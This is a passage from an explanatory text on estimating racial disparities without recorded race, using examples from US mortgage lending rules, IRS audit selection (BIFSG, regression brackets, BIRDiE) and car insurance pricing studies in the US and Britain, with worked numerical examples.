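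Some states continue to enforce disparate impact themselves. In September 2026, 14 state attorneys general issued guidance saying they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending and other areas (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey had already adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule that covers home lending in December 2025. The Mortgage Bankers Association, the industry's national trade group, has sued to block it (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The association complains that its members must now spend money checking whether their underwriting, pricing and servicing produce unequal results.

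In its suit, filed in September, the association also claims that under the rule, someone challenging a lender's policy can use national, state or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and need not show that the gap is large or statistically significant. No court had ruled on these claims when the association sued.

An audit's result can depend on the comparison group. Suppose Black residents make up 15% of a state's population but only 8% of a lender's applicants and 8% of those it approves. The lender's records then show no gap in approval rates, but it has only about half as many Black borrowers as the census figure would predict. This may be because the lender discourages Black customers from applying, or because fewer of them are looking for a mortgage. Neither comparison can identify the cause, because the lender's records omit people who never applied and the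 census figure does not account for differences in demand.

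## Income tax audits in the United States

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not know taxpayers' race when it selects returns to audit. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, nevertheless estimate that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. The study began as a working paper in January 2023, and the version published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) gives the same range.

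The two ends of the range come from applying two assignment schemes to the same tax returns. The tax study states the conditions under which the true value must lie between them, and tests those conditions on taxpayers whose race is known.

### Estimating race from tax returns

The researchers used about 148 million returns for the tax year 2014, of which the IRS had selected 780,627 (0.53%) for an ordinary audit. They estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black with BIFSG, the variant of BISG that adds first names, because first names predict better than surnames whether an American is Black. The first-name data came from mortgage applications, the surname data from the 2010 census, and the location data from census block groups, which typically contain 600 to 3,000 people. All three were available for 73% of returns, and the team used whichever it had for the rest.

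For a married couple filing jointly, the estimate covers only the primary filer. The comparison group is everyone who is not Black, and includes Hispanic people of any race and people who report several races.

The average probability of being Black was 12.2%, which matches the census figure for the population. But names and addresses left many people's race uncertain. Only 4.4% of taxpayers had a 90% or higher probability of being Black.

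To test the probabilities, Treasury economists matched about 2.5 million taxpayers by name and address to North Carolina's voter register, which records self-reported race. The probabilities were roughly accurate, although they seemed somewhat too low for low-income workers who claimed a tax credit. Labelling people as Black when their probability passed a cut-off would have worked badly. With a 50% cut-off, about a third of the people labelled Black were not, and the rule missed about a third of Black taxpayers. A 90% cut-off identified only 29% of Black taxpayers.

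### Two estimates and the conditions for a bracket

Let B be 1 if a taxpayer is Black and 0 otherwise, and let b be the estimated probability that the taxpayer is Black. Let Y be 1 if the IRS audits the taxpayer and 0 otherwise. The true gap D is the audit rate of Black taxpayers minus the audit rate of all other taxpayers.

The first estimate, the weighted gap, uses proportional weighting. Each taxpayer counts with weight b towards the Black audit rate and 1 − b towards the non-Black audit rate.

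For the second, the researchers fit a straight line through the audit outcomes:

Y = α + βb + error

This method applies composition regression to individuals. The regression line predicts an audit rate of α for someone who is certainly not Black and α + β for someone who certainly is, so the slope β is the estimated gap.

If the probabilities are accurate and the sample is very large, the errors are

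weighted gap = D − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] ÷ Var(B)
regression gap = D + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] ÷ Var(b)

Both follow from splitting a covariance into a part within groups and a part between them. The covariance of audits with race is D × Var(B), which is the sum of E[Cov(Y, B | b)], the part among people with the same probability, and Cov(Y, b). The weighted estimate is Cov(Y, b) divided by Var(B), so it omits the first part. The regression slope is Cov(Y, b) divided by Var(b), and here Cov(Y, b) is itself the sum of E[Cov(Y, b | B)], the part among people of the same race, and D × Var(b).

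The weighted gap is therefore a lower limit if E[Cov(Y, B | b)] is zero or positive, meaning that among taxpayers with the same estimated probability of being Black, the IRS on average audits Black taxpayers at least as often as others. The regression gap is an upper limit if E[Cov(Y, b | B)] is zero or positive, meaning that among taxpayers of the same race, the IRS on average audits those with names and addresses more typical of Black Americans at least as often as others.

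Elzayn and colleagues had reasons to expect both conditions to hold. Black Americans are less likely to be married, and unmarried taxpayers may be more likely to face questions about which children they can claim. Names and addresses don't fully capture this difference in marriage rates, so audit rates should differ between Black and other taxpayers with the same estimated probability of being Black. The second condition is plausible because some research has found worse economic outcomes among Black people with distinctively Black names, and audit rates fall as income rises over part of the income range.

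If both covariances are negative, the upper and lower limits swap. If one is positive and the other negative, both estimates err in the same direction and the true value is not between them, as in the worked example with the lender that favours group b.

The weighted gap always equals the regression gap multiplied by γ, the positive fraction from the worked example. The two estimates therefore always agree on which group the IRS audits more, so their agreement does not confirm either one. Support for the bracket has to come from evidence about the two covariances. The bounds of Kallus and colleagues don't need such evidence, but here they were too wide to show even the direction of the gap.

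### Testing the conditions

With the North Carolina data, the researchers could calculate both covariances directly. For the first, they sorted taxpayers into a hundred groups by estimated probability, measured how audits varied with self-reported race within each group, and averaged the results. For the second, they measured how audits varied with the estimated probability, separately for Black taxpayers and for the others. The table shows the covariances multiplied by 10,000.

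| Matched taxpayers in North Carolina | E[Cov(Y, B \| b)] | E[Cov(Y, b \| B)] | True gap in audit rates (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.76 | 2.03 | 0.84 |
| Claimants of the Earned Income Tax Credit | 14.68 | 8.76 | 1.85 |
| Everyone else | 1.65 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

Both conditions clearly hold for taxpayers as a whole and for claimants of the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for low- and middle-income workers. They still held after the team weighted the sample to resemble the whole country, and voter data from six other Southern states gave similar results.

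The table also indicates how much weighting misses. The appendix figures imply that about 20% of the matched taxpayers are Black, which makes Var(B) about 0.16. Dividing 0.000576 by 0.16 gives a shortfall of nearly 0.4 percentage points, so weighting would miss a little under half of the true gap in North Carolina. (This calculation is not in the paper and assumes accurate probabilities.)

The second condition is doubtful for people who do not claim the EITC. Their covariance is zero in the table and slightly negative in the weighted sample, though the negative value could be due to chance. The regression gap may therefore not be an upper limit for them. Elzayn and colleagues report that the true gap in North Carolina was slightly larger than the regression estimate. The same problem may affect married couples who claim the EITC and some higher-income taxpayers. For these people, the study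 gives a lower limit but no reliable upper limit.

Tests in a few states cannot prove that the conditions hold nationally. Reassuringly, though, the true gap in North Carolina, weighted to resemble the country, was 1.28 points, which is inside the national bracket.

### The gap in audit rates

The national estimates for 2014 are:

| Taxpayers | Scheme | Audit rate, Black | Audit rate, others | Gap (points) | Ratio |
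|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Proportional weighting | 1.24% | 0.43% | 0.81 | 2.9 |
| All | Regression | 1.71% | 0.36% | 1.34 | 4.7 |
| EITC claimants | Proportional weighting | 2.99% | 1.04% | 1.95 | 2.9 |
| EITC claimants | Regression | 3.73% | 0.85% | 2.89 | 4.4 |
| Everyone else | Proportional weighting | 0.40% | 0.30% | 0.10 | 1.3 |
| Everyone else | Regression | 0.47% | 0.29% | 0.18 | 1.6 |

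Sampling error is tiny because there are so many returns, but uncertainty in the race probabilities widens the overall range to between about 0.73 and 1.46 points.

Estimating race from addresses alone gave a wider range for the gap, 0.70 to 1.74 percentage points, because addresses are a less informative proxy. Several other ways of calculating the probabilities also gave higher audit rates for Black taxpayers, and the pattern was similar in 2010, 2012, 2016 and 2018. The choice of scheme therefore affects the estimated size of the disparity, but an auditor would have found a disparity with either scheme.

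Derby, Dowd and Mortenson (2025), in *Statistical Bias In Racial and Ethnic Disparity Estimates Using Bayesian Estimation*, tested BIFSG on tax records combined with data on race and ethnicity. They found that it overstates the probability that non-White people are White and understates the difference between White and non-White taxpayers in the EITC. These errors matter for the bracket because its proof requires accurate probabilities. Elzayn and colleagues tried to correct for them with the North Carolina data, which moved the bracket's limits to 0.77 and 1.62 points. They also cite an earlier draft by Derby and colleagues that independently confirmed the audit disparity among residents of certain tax-subsidised apartments.

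### Possible causes

About 19% of taxpayers claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) in 2014. The credit is refundable, so the government pays claimants any part of it that exceeds the tax they owe. The IRS audited 1.45% of claimants but only 0.31% of other taxpayers. Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit, so earlier writers had suspected that the higher audit rate for claimants explained the racial disparity in audits.

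Differences in how many people claim the earned income tax credit (EITC) explain only part of the racial gap in audit rates, because the gap is larger among claimants than in the whole population. In the main breakdown, differences in audit rates among claimants account for 70% to 73% of the total gap, and differences in how many people claim account for 20% to 21%. Other reasonable breakdowns put the share from audit rates among claimants between 32% and 83%. The working-paper version of *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* called EITC audits the main source of the disparity, while the published version more cautiously calls them an important driver.

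Deliberate discrimination is an unlikely cause among claimants, because a largely automated process selects their returns and race is not an input. The researchers could not rule out discrimination for higher-income taxpayers, whose selection may involve more human judgement. The IRS conducts 94% of claimants' audits by post, mostly before it pays the refund. If a claimant does not respond in time, the IRS generally disallows the claim, so an audit can cost a low-income family a large payment even if they were entitled to it.

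Black claimants tended to underreport more tax, but the researchers still estimated a higher audit rate for them than for other claimants at every level of underreporting. Ordinary audits could not support this comparison, because they reveal errors only on the returns that the IRS chose to examine. The researchers therefore also used 71,878 returns from 2010 to 2014 that the IRS had selected at random and checked almost line by line.

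### What the algorithm is told to find

The team also used the random audits to simulate other ways of choosing returns. One hypothetical rule selects the claimants who underreported the most tax, based on the true amounts. A realistic version uses amounts predicted by a machine learning model. The team then repeated both simulations with the narrower aim of finding overclaimed refundable credits such as the EITC. All the simulated rules audit 1.45% of claimants, as the IRS did.

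| Selection rule | Black audit rate (weighting) | Other audit rate (weighting) | Gap from regression (points) | Underreporting found per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% | 2.9 | – |
| Largest credit overclaims, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% | 2.6 | $2.3 billion |
| Largest credit overclaims, known | 2.31% | 1.23% | 1.7 | $4.0 billion |
| Largest total underreporting, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% | −1.9 | $4.1 billion |
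| Largest total underreporting, known | 0.74% | 1.63% | −1.3 | $8.9 billion |

The algorithm selects Black claimants more often when it targets overclaimed credits and less often when it targets all underreported tax. Public documents describe the main EITC audit programme as a search for people who do not qualify for credits, and selecting claimants by predicted overclaims produces almost the same racial gap as the actual selection. The researchers conclude that the choice of target contributes substantially to the disparity.

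The reason is that Black claimants and other claimants tend to misreport in different ways. By the weighted estimate, 26.6% of Black claimants had wrongly claimed a dependant, compared with 16.3% of others. The rules on claiming children are complicated. For example, someone who lives with an unmarried partner generally cannot claim the partner's child, even if they help support the child. Such mistakes produce large credit overclaims, but the largest sums of unreported tax come from people who hide so much business income that they appear poor enough for the EITC, and those people are disproportionately not Black.

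The target does not explain the whole gap, because a rule using the true overclaims would produce a weighted gap of only 1.1 points, compared with the actual gap of nearly 2. Prediction errors may account for some of the difference. For example, the IRS uses birth certificates to check who a child's parents are, and the father's details are missing more often for children whom Black taxpayers claim.

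These simulations are less certain than the main result. The two gaps for each rule have the same sign by construction, and few of the randomly audited returns also appear in the North Carolina sample, which makes the conditions for a bracket hard to check. Still, the reversal is large, and the evidence on types of error credibly explains it.

Targeting predicted total underreporting would also raise annual examination costs from about $13 million to $134 million. An audit of an EITC return with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. The extra $1.8 billion of underreporting found would far exceed the extra cost, but in the short term the IRS might have to audit fewer claimants because it has a limited number of trained examiners.

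### The response of the IRS

In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, wrote to the Senate Finance Committee about the study. WRVO (2023) reports that the agency's initial findings supported the conclusion that it may audit Black taxpayers at disproportionate rates, but Werfel cautioned that those findings would evolve as the work continued. According to the letter as quoted by LA Focus, the IRS was considering whether to focus audit selection on broader tax issues instead of EITC overclaims, which is close to the change that the simulations support.

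Werfel later confirmed the disparity in a briefing. The Senate Finance Committee's *Readout of Briefing with IRS Commissioner Werfel* reports that the agency had begun changing its selection algorithms and shifting enforcement from low-income taxpayers towards high earners, partnerships and large corporations.

One of the changes, described in the Treasury Department's *Letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024), was to stop the algorithms from choosing a fixed number of cases from certain streams of returns. A fixed number made little sense because many EITC claimants file early in the season, and those who file late are very different. The IRS now adjusts its selection as returns arrive and picks the cases likely to be most productive.

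However, if "productive" means finding the largest credit overclaims, the simulations suggest that a large gap would remain. The published estimates stop at tax year 2018, so they cannot show whether the changes worked. Researchers could find out by applying the same bracket to later returns.

### Surnames as an instrument

The range for all taxpayers is wide, from 0.81 to 1.34 points. McCartan and colleagues, including three of the researchers from the tax-audit study, developed a method called BIRDiE (Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation) that gives a single estimate.

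It addresses a weakness of proportional weighting. Suppose that 200 voters, all either Black or White, live in one tract. A hundred of them have a surname that makes them 90% likely to be Black, and the other hundred have a surname that makes them 20% likely. In the first hundred, 75 are registered as Democrats, and in the second, 40.

Weighting does not account for any difference in party between Black and White voters with the same surname. It estimates that 69% of Black voters and 44% of White voters are Democrats, a gap of 25 points. If Black voters are more likely to be Democrats than White voters with the same surname, the true gap is larger. BISG's errors are then correlated with party, because the voters whose probability of being Black it underestimates are disproportionately Democrats. Weighting counts part of their registrations toward the White average, which brings the two averages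 closer together.

BIRDiE uses a different assumption, that surnames make no difference among people of the same race in the same place. Let u be the share of Democrats among Black voters and v the share among White voters, in percent. The two surnames give two equations:

75 = 0.9u + 0.1v
40 = 0.2u + 0.8v

The solution is u = 80 and v = 30, a gap of 50 points. Statisticians would call the surname an *instrument* because it provides information about race and is assumed to be related to the outcome only through race. Most places have many more surnames than racial groups, so there are more than enough equations.

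BIRDiE uses the same arithmetic as composition regression, with surnames in place of neighbourhoods. The regression in the tax-audit study compares taxpayers across the whole country, so any other factor that makes the IRS audit more people in heavily Black areas inflates its estimate. BIRDiE can compare people within one place, so it allows for such differences between areas.

Solving the equations directly can give impossible rates, as composition regression does, so BIRDiE fits a statistical model that keeps every rate between 0 and 100%. It starts from the BISG probabilities and estimates each group's rate. Then it updates each person's probability by Bayes' rule to take account of the outcome:

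updated probability of r = P(Y | r, place) × BISG probability of r ÷ the sum of these products over all groups

The model re-estimates the rates from the updated probabilities and repeats both steps until the results settle. In the example, a Democrat with the first surname ends up with a 96% probability of being Black, and anyone else with that surname ends up with a 72% probability. Proportional weighting with these new probabilities gives the correct rates, 80% and 30%. The contextual proxies in the mortgage tests also used the outcome to estimate race, but they had to be trained on records with known race, which BIRDiE doesn't need if its assumption holds.

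### Tests on voters and results for a tax deduction

McCartan and colleagues published a revised version of their test on North Carolina voters in 2025. In that version, the true Black–White gap in Democratic registration is 54.6 points, and BIRDiE estimates it at 48.8, almost unchanged from the draft. The weighted estimate fell from 24.1 points in the draft to 16.8. The highest-probability rule gave 32.5 points in the draft.

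With the highest-probability rule, McCartan and colleagues predicted the race of 76.2% of voters correctly from surname and county, and 79.6% from surname and census block. But the more precise predictions only slightly improved the estimates of party registration by race, whichever method they used. They therefore advise researchers to make sure that the probabilities are right on average before trying to make them more precise. BIRDiE was far more accurate than the older methods for White and Black voters. For Hispanic, Asian and Native American voters, all the methods had fairly small errors.

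The team then applied BIRDiE to the mortgage interest deduction, which cost the US government about $25 billion in 2019. Homeowners can claim it only if they itemise their deductions, and about 90% of taxpayers do not. The draft gives these estimates from 17 million returns for 2019:

| Group | Share claiming the deduction | Average deduction among claimants |
|---|---|---|
| White | 10.6% | $13,500 |
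| Black | 6.5% | $9,700 |
| Hispanic | 4.6% | $13,000 |
| Asian | 12% | $17,300 |

Lower home ownership can explain the lower claim rate among Black taxpayers. It cannot fully explain the claim rate among Hispanic taxpayers, which is 2.5 percentage points below what the team would expect from the number who have mortgages. It also does not explain why Black claimants deduct $3,800 less than White claimants on average.

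The IRS has no race data to check these figures against. The voter test is encouraging, but surnames could be unrelated to party within a racial group and still related to income or mortgage size.

### When the surname assumption is doubtful

The assumption clearly fails when someone uses names to make a decision, such as when an employer rejects applicants whose names sound Black or a political campaign chooses whom to contact by surname. People of the same race in the same place then have different outcomes because of their names. Weighting can be the better method in such cases. If a manager sees only an applicant's name, address and qualifications, and the auditor uses all three to calculate the race probabilities, weighting gives the right answer.

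Broad racial categories cause problems even when nobody looks at names. An Asian American called Gupta probably has Indian ancestry, and Indian Americans tend to have higher incomes than many other Asian groups. The surname therefore helps predict the outcome beyond what the category "Asian" does. This makes the high figures for Asian taxpayers in the deduction study less certain than those for White taxpayers.

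First names are riskier to use than surnames because parents choose them, and the choice can reflect income or education. BIRDiE's developers warn about this problem. It also helps explain why the regression in the tax-audit study, which used first names, gives an upper limit on the gap rather than its true size.

A modest violation can still leave the estimate close to the truth. In the example with 200 voters, suppose that people with the first surname are 5 points more likely to be Democrats than others of the same race. The true gap is then 53.5 points, while solving the equations gives 57.1 and weighting gives about 28.

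Researchers can also look for violations by grouping surnames by origin. McCartan and colleagues did this for North Carolina with nine groups. Among people of the same race in the same place, those with surnames such as Smith and Brown, which are common in families that have been in the country for many generations, were slightly less likely to be Democrats. Accounting for the nine groups changed the estimated registration rates by only 1 point on average. The check can detect only differences between the groups that the researcher defines.

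*ℓBISG* (2026), a paper on predicting race without the census surname table, describes BIRDiE's assumption as often more credible than the one behind weighting. That seems right for party registration, where race matters a great deal among neighbours and surnames probably matter little. The case is weaker for tax audits, because even if the IRS never looks at surnames, they can be related to marriage, self-employment or the children people claim, all of which affect the chance of an audit.

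## Car insurance prices

Car insurers generally do not know a customer's race, but they use the customer's address to set prices. Neighbours with the same car, age and driving record get the same quote whatever their race, while an identical driver a few miles away may get a different one. Many auditors have therefore labelled areas instead of individuals, comparing quotes for the same driver in areas with many and with few minority residents. They disagree with insurers about whether higher claims costs explain the difference.

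### Minority ZIP codes in four states

In April 2017 the newsroom ProPublica and the magazine Consumer Reports published an audit of liability insurance, which pays for the injuries and damage a driver causes to others. The audit covered California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas, the only states where regulators had data on claims payments by ZIP code, according to the Associated Press (2017).

ProPublica's *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices* draws on 30 million quotes obtained from a data company, Quadrant Information Services. Its main comparison uses a single driver, a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit and a clean record who drives a 2016 Toyota Camry. The article explains that keeping the driver the same removes every influence on price except geography. Repeating the analysis with 43 other driver profiles gave similar results.

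To account for risk, the reporters calculated an average loss for each ZIP code, which is the total that all insurers paid out in liability claims divided by the number of insured cars. For each insurer, they then fitted one curve of premium against average loss in minority ZIP codes and another in all other ZIP codes. The final ratio compares the two curves only in risky areas, where the average loss exceeded $250 per car, or $200 in Illinois.

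The rule for calling a ZIP code "minority" differed between states:

| State | Rule for a minority ZIP code | Insurers charging at least 10% more there at similar risk |
|---|---|---|
| California | Over 66% minority, income below the median, and more uninsured drivers than average | 8 of 21 |
| Texas | Over 66% minority | 9 of 18 |
| Missouri | Over 50% minority | 21 of 25 |
| Illinois | Over 50% minority | 33 of 34 |

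In Illinois, nearly every insurer charged more in minority ZIP codes at every level of risk. In the other three states, the difference appeared only where losses were high.

A trade association had answered an earlier study by calling insurance rates "color-blind and solely based on risk", and an industry group called the 2017 findings flawed. Comparing areas with the same average losses is a sensible way to test the association's claim, but average loss is a rough measure because it covers every driver and insurer in the ZIP code, while the quote is one insurer's price for one careful driver. ProPublica could compare the state's loss figures with an insurer's own only for Nationwide, which had disclosed its losses in a California filing. The two sets of figures correlated only moderately (0.43). Using Nationwide's losses instead of the state's increased the gap for its subsidiary Allied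 from 14% to 21%.

Such a gap could arise under California's rules without anybody using race. Where claims data are too sparse, insurers may group neighbouring ZIP codes. A risky ZIP code then gets the average risk of its group, so its residents pay less than the state's loss data would justify. The insurers with the largest disparities in California all disclosed using this method. If it lowers prices mainly in risky areas with fewer minority residents, equally risky minority areas will look overcharged by comparison.

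The Illinois results depend heavily on the comparison group. Across the state, 33 insurers charged at least 10% more in minority ZIP codes, but only eight did when ProPublica compared ZIP codes within Chicago. State Farm's main company charged 19% more in minority ZIP codes statewide and slightly less within the city. This is partly because a 1972 law makes each insurer charge one price for bodily injury cover throughout Chicago, so only the price of property damage cover can vary. The rest of the gap between the statewide and Chicago results may come from price differences between Chicago and other parts of Illinois, which would appear in the statewide comparison as differences between minority and other ZIP codes.

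### What another cut-off would show

An invented example shows how much the label matters. Three ZIP codes have the same population and the same average loss, and 20%, 60% and 90% of their residents belong to minorities. Insurer A charges $600, $610 and $720 in them. Insurer B charges $600, $690 and $720. The table gives the extra cost for minority areas or residents:

| Scheme | Insurer A | Insurer B |
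|---|---|---|
| Label with a 50% cut-off | 10.8% | 17.5% |
| Label with a 66% cut-off | 19.0% | 11.6% |
| Proportional weighting | 8.9% | 9.2% |

Insurer B looks much worse than insurer A under the cut-off used in Missouri and Illinois, but the order reverses under the Texas cut-off because the middle ZIP code moves into the comparison group. Auditors should therefore be wary of ranking states or insurers that have different cut-offs.

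Proportional weighting puts both insurers below 10% because it counts the minority residents of the cheap ZIP code and the White residents of the expensive ones, whom the labels leave out. Since everyone in a ZIP code would get the same quote for this standard driver, weighting gives the exact difference between the average quotes for minority and White residents. Applying it to the four states would probably reduce the number of insurers above 10%. Also including low-risk ZIP codes, where three of the states showed no comparable gap, would reduce the number further.

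The California label also places a ZIP code that is 70% minority but has above-average income in the comparison group. The results for California therefore compare poor minority areas with everywhere else, and could partly reflect poverty.

### Eight British postcodes

Citizens Advice, a British charity, published two audits of car insurance in 2022. The first did not need a scheme for assigning ethnicity, because about 18,000 people who came to the charity for help with debt had reported both their ethnicity and their insurance costs. People of colour paid £250 a year more than White people on average, and Hann, Lynn and colleagues report in *Discriminatory Pricing* that the pattern held in a regression analysis. However, people with debt problems may not be typical drivers, and the charity had no data on their insurance claims.

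For the second audit, researchers collected 649 quotes for six invented customers in eight postcodes. Citizens Advice compared postcodes where more than 85% of residents were White with those where more than half, or more than 85%, were people of colour. Quotes were at least £280 higher where people of colour were the majority, and the difference grew with their share of the population. The charity called this an "ethnicity penalty" and reported that crime, deprivation, road accidents and population density could not explain it. However, eight postcodes are too few to separate the effects of those four factors from that of ethnicity.

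In The Independent's *Motorists paying ‘ethnicity penalty’ for car insurance, says Citizens Advice*, the Association of British Insurers replied that insurers never use ethnicity, and that two people of different ethnicities in the same postcode pay the same premium if all other factors are equal. This is compatible with Citizens Advice's finding, which concerns differences between postcodes. The charity also said that everyone in an affected postcode pays the higher price.

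The published figures also allow a rough version of proportional weighting. The charity estimated that 26% of people of colour in England live in affected areas, compared with 2% of White people. About 31% of the people in those areas are White. If drivers there pay £283 extra and nobody else does, the average extra cost is £74 for people of colour and £6 for White people. The gap is then £68 a year, about a quarter of the headline figure. The charity's report does not include this calculation. The gap would be larger if prices also rise in areas where people of colour make up, say, 30% of residents, which the charity's labels leave out.

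Journalists at BBC Verify later collected thousands of quotes for identical drivers at different addresses. Motor Finance Online reports that quotes were a third higher in some of the English areas with the largest minority populations, even where accidents and crime were similar.

### The regulator's data on claims

The charity and the BBC didn't have insurers' claims data, but the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British regulator, could demand it. *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, the FCA study by Barakov, Barrett and colleagues, covers 6.1 million policies from insurers with 57% of the market. Croucher (2025) reported the findings in December 2025 in *FCA Links Car Insurance 'Ethnicity Penalty' To Claims Rates*.

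The policies did not record ethnicity, so the researchers matched each postcode to a census neighbourhood of 1,000 to 3,000 people. They then used composition regression rather than labelling the neighbourhoods. The outcome was the logarithm of the premium, and the explanatory variables included the neighbourhood's minority share, the driver's age, whether the area was urban or rural, the type of policy, and the insurer's own prediction of the policy's claims cost.

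The table shows results for four of the places in the study. The fourth column gives the premium the regression implies for the same policies in an entirely White area.

| Place | Minority share | Average premium | Premium if the area were entirely White | Unexplained difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipswich | 6% | £356 | £352 | £4 |
| Bristol | 22% | £515 | £501 | £14 |
| Brixton | 35% | £635 | £613 | £22 |
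| Luton | 43% | £627 | £599 | £28 |

Without the adjustments, the difference for Luton was almost £300, close to the charity's £280. The two studies therefore found similar price differences, but they differ on how much of the gap reflects risk. The choice of assignment scheme explains little of that disagreement.

The scheme affects how large the remaining difference looks. Luton's £28 difference is about 5% of the premium. Projecting it from a 43% minority share to 100% gives a difference of about 11% between an entirely minority area and an entirely White one. But 90% of the neighbourhoods have a minority share below 48.5%, so this projection goes beyond most of the data. A 50% cut-off would label fewer than one neighbourhood in ten as minority. Proportional weighting would give a difference of less than 11%, because the average minority resident's neighbourhood and the average White resident's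 differ in minority share by far less than 100 percentage points.

A more serious concern is that adjusting for the insurers' own predictions of claims could hide overcharging. Suppose insurers overestimate claims in minority areas by £50 per policy and charge accordingly. Drivers there would be overpaying, but the regression would treat the £50 as a legitimate cost. To check, Barakov and colleagues compared predicted claims with actual payments. Predictions were too high by a similar amount almost everywhere, with a somewhat larger error in the tenth of areas with the highest minority shares. As a percentage of predicted claims, the error fell as the minority share rose. These results give little support to the idea that biased predictions explain the higher prices. The comparison is not conclusive because payments were missing or zero for 53% of policies, and the researchers could not always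 tell a missing figure from a policy without a claim.

The British study is far stronger evidence than eight postcodes about how prices compare with predicted claims. It does not refute the American results, which concern other insurers under different rules. The £300 is still a difference in what drivers in Luton pay, and someone concerned about affordability may care more about it than about the £28.

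### How wrong labels mix the groups

An insurer has data on individual customers, so to test its own decisions it can try to assign a race to each customer and use the labels in a regression. In March 2026 Xin and colleagues published a test of this approach on 1,851,858 North Carolina voters who had reported their own race, had driving licences and lived in the 100 ZIP codes with the most voters.

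Insurers do not publish what each voter pays, so the team used the average monthly premium for the voter's ZIP code, age group and sex, as quoted for a standard driver with a clean record, good credit and a 2017 Honda Accord. It estimated race with BIFSG, which combines names and addresses, and assigned each voter the race with the highest probability.

If a regression contains only race labels, it compares simple averages. The coefficient for Black is the average premium of everyone labelled Black minus the average of everyone labelled White, when White is the reference group. Some people with each label belong to other groups. Let n(k→j) be the number of people from group k who receive label j, and let βₖ be the true average premium of group k. If wrongly labelled people pay the average for their own group, then

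average for label j = Σ n(k→j) βₖ ÷ Σ n(k→j)

where both sums run over all the true groups k. The counts n(k→j) make up the *confusion matrix*, a table of true groups against assigned labels. Each label's average is a mixture of the true averages, with weights from that table.

For example, suppose 1,000 drivers are either Black or White:

| True group | Labelled Black | Labelled White | True average premium |
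|---|---|---|---|
| Black (300) | 200 | 100 | $60 |
| White (700) | 50 | 650 | $50 |

The averages for the two labels are

labelled Black: (200 × 60 + 50 × 50) ÷ 250 = $58.00
labelled White: (100 × 60 + 650 × 50) ÷ 750 = $51.33

The labels are correct for 85% of the drivers, but the regression gives a gap of $6.67, a third less than the true gap of $10. With two groups, mislabelling always multiplies the true gap by p − q, where p is the proportion of people labelled Black who are Black and q is the proportion of people labelled White who are Black. Here p − q is 0.80 − 0.13 = 0.67.

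Xin and colleagues prove that mixing reduces the overall variation between groups if errors in opposite directions balance, so that, for instance, as many Black people are labelled White as White people are labelled Black. In their data, 140,072 Black voters were labelled White and 82,036 White voters were labelled Black, so the errors between these two groups are not "comparatively balanced", as they claim.

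The result holds even if the errors do not balance. Mixing replaces each person's true group average with the mean of those averages among everyone who has the same label. These means cannot vary more than the original averages, by the law of total variance, which divides variation into a part between labels and a part within them. The result applies to variation across all the groups together, so with more than two groups, the gap between a particular pair could still grow.

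### How errors linked to location enlarge the gap

The table gives the difference between each group's average premium and that of White voters, in dollars a month. The column for mixing alone shows the differences the labels would produce if everyone paid the average for their true group.

| Group | Reported race | Mixing alone | Proxy race | Reported race, full controls | Proxy race, full controls |
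|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 2.041 | 1.677 | 1.765 | 1.180 | 1.183 |
| Black | 2.655 | 1.712 | 3.421 | 1.736 | 2.272 |
| Hispanic | 3.546 | 2.524 | 3.323 | 1.081 | 1.137 |
| Others | 2.533 | 1.330 | 2.928 | 1.342 | 1.386 |

The confusion matrix reproduces the figure of $1.712 for Black voters. Among those labelled Black, 74% are Black and 22% are White, and the group's average is $2.084 above the true White average. The White label also includes many people from other groups, mostly Black voters, which raises its average by $0.372 and leaves a difference of $1.712. About 40% of the shrinkage in the gap therefore comes from labelling people from other groups as White.

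However, an auditor who used the labels would find a gap of $3.421, 29% larger than the true gap. The mixing formula assumes that mislabelled people are typical of their groups, but here they are not, because BIFSG uses the ZIP code to guess race and the ZIP code also determines the premium. A White voter in a mostly Black ZIP code is more likely than other White voters to be labelled Black and to face the higher premiums common in such areas. Likewise, a Black voter in a mostly White ZIP code is more likely to be labelled White and tends to face a lower premium.

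The invented example can include this effect. Keep the same labels and the same true averages of $60 and $50, but suppose that the 50 White drivers labelled Black pay $58 because of where they live. The 100 Black drivers labelled White pay $54, and the 200 labelled correctly pay $63. The averages become

labelled Black: (200 × 63 + 50 × 58) ÷ 250 = $62
labelled White: (100 × 54 + 650 × 49.38) ÷ 750 = $50

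The estimated gap is now $12. The true gap is $10, and mixing alone would give an estimate of $6.67. The wrong labels put White drivers with high premiums into the Black average and Black drivers with low premiums into the White average. In North Carolina, this effect more than offset the mixing for Black voters. For Hispanic voters, it did not quite offset the mixing, so the estimate was 6% too low.

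Xin and colleagues at one point describe the final column without controls as the result of adding back "residual noise". Chance is unlikely to have doubled the estimate in a sample this large, and their second experiment, which compared the number of labels with the actual number of voters in each ZIP code, supports the explanation based on location. In ZIP codes with 1,000 more Black voters than the overall average would imply, the count of Black labels was inflated by about 224 relative to other ZIP codes, so the rule makes ZIP codes look more segregated than they are.

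That interpretation requires correcting the paper, which defines the error as actual voters minus labels. Under that definition, the result would mean the opposite. But the confusion matrix has 54,144 fewer Black labels than Black voters, or 541.44 per ZIP code, and the regression's intercept is −541.44, so the team must have subtracted voters from labels.

The last two columns control for age, sex, and the ZIP code's median family income, poverty and unemployment. With these controls, proxy race and reported race give almost the same results for every group except Black voters. For Black voters, proxy race still overstates the gap by 31%. According to the paper, proxies can shrink or enlarge disparities, but its fully adjusted results show hardly any shrinkage.

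### How far the North Carolina result goes

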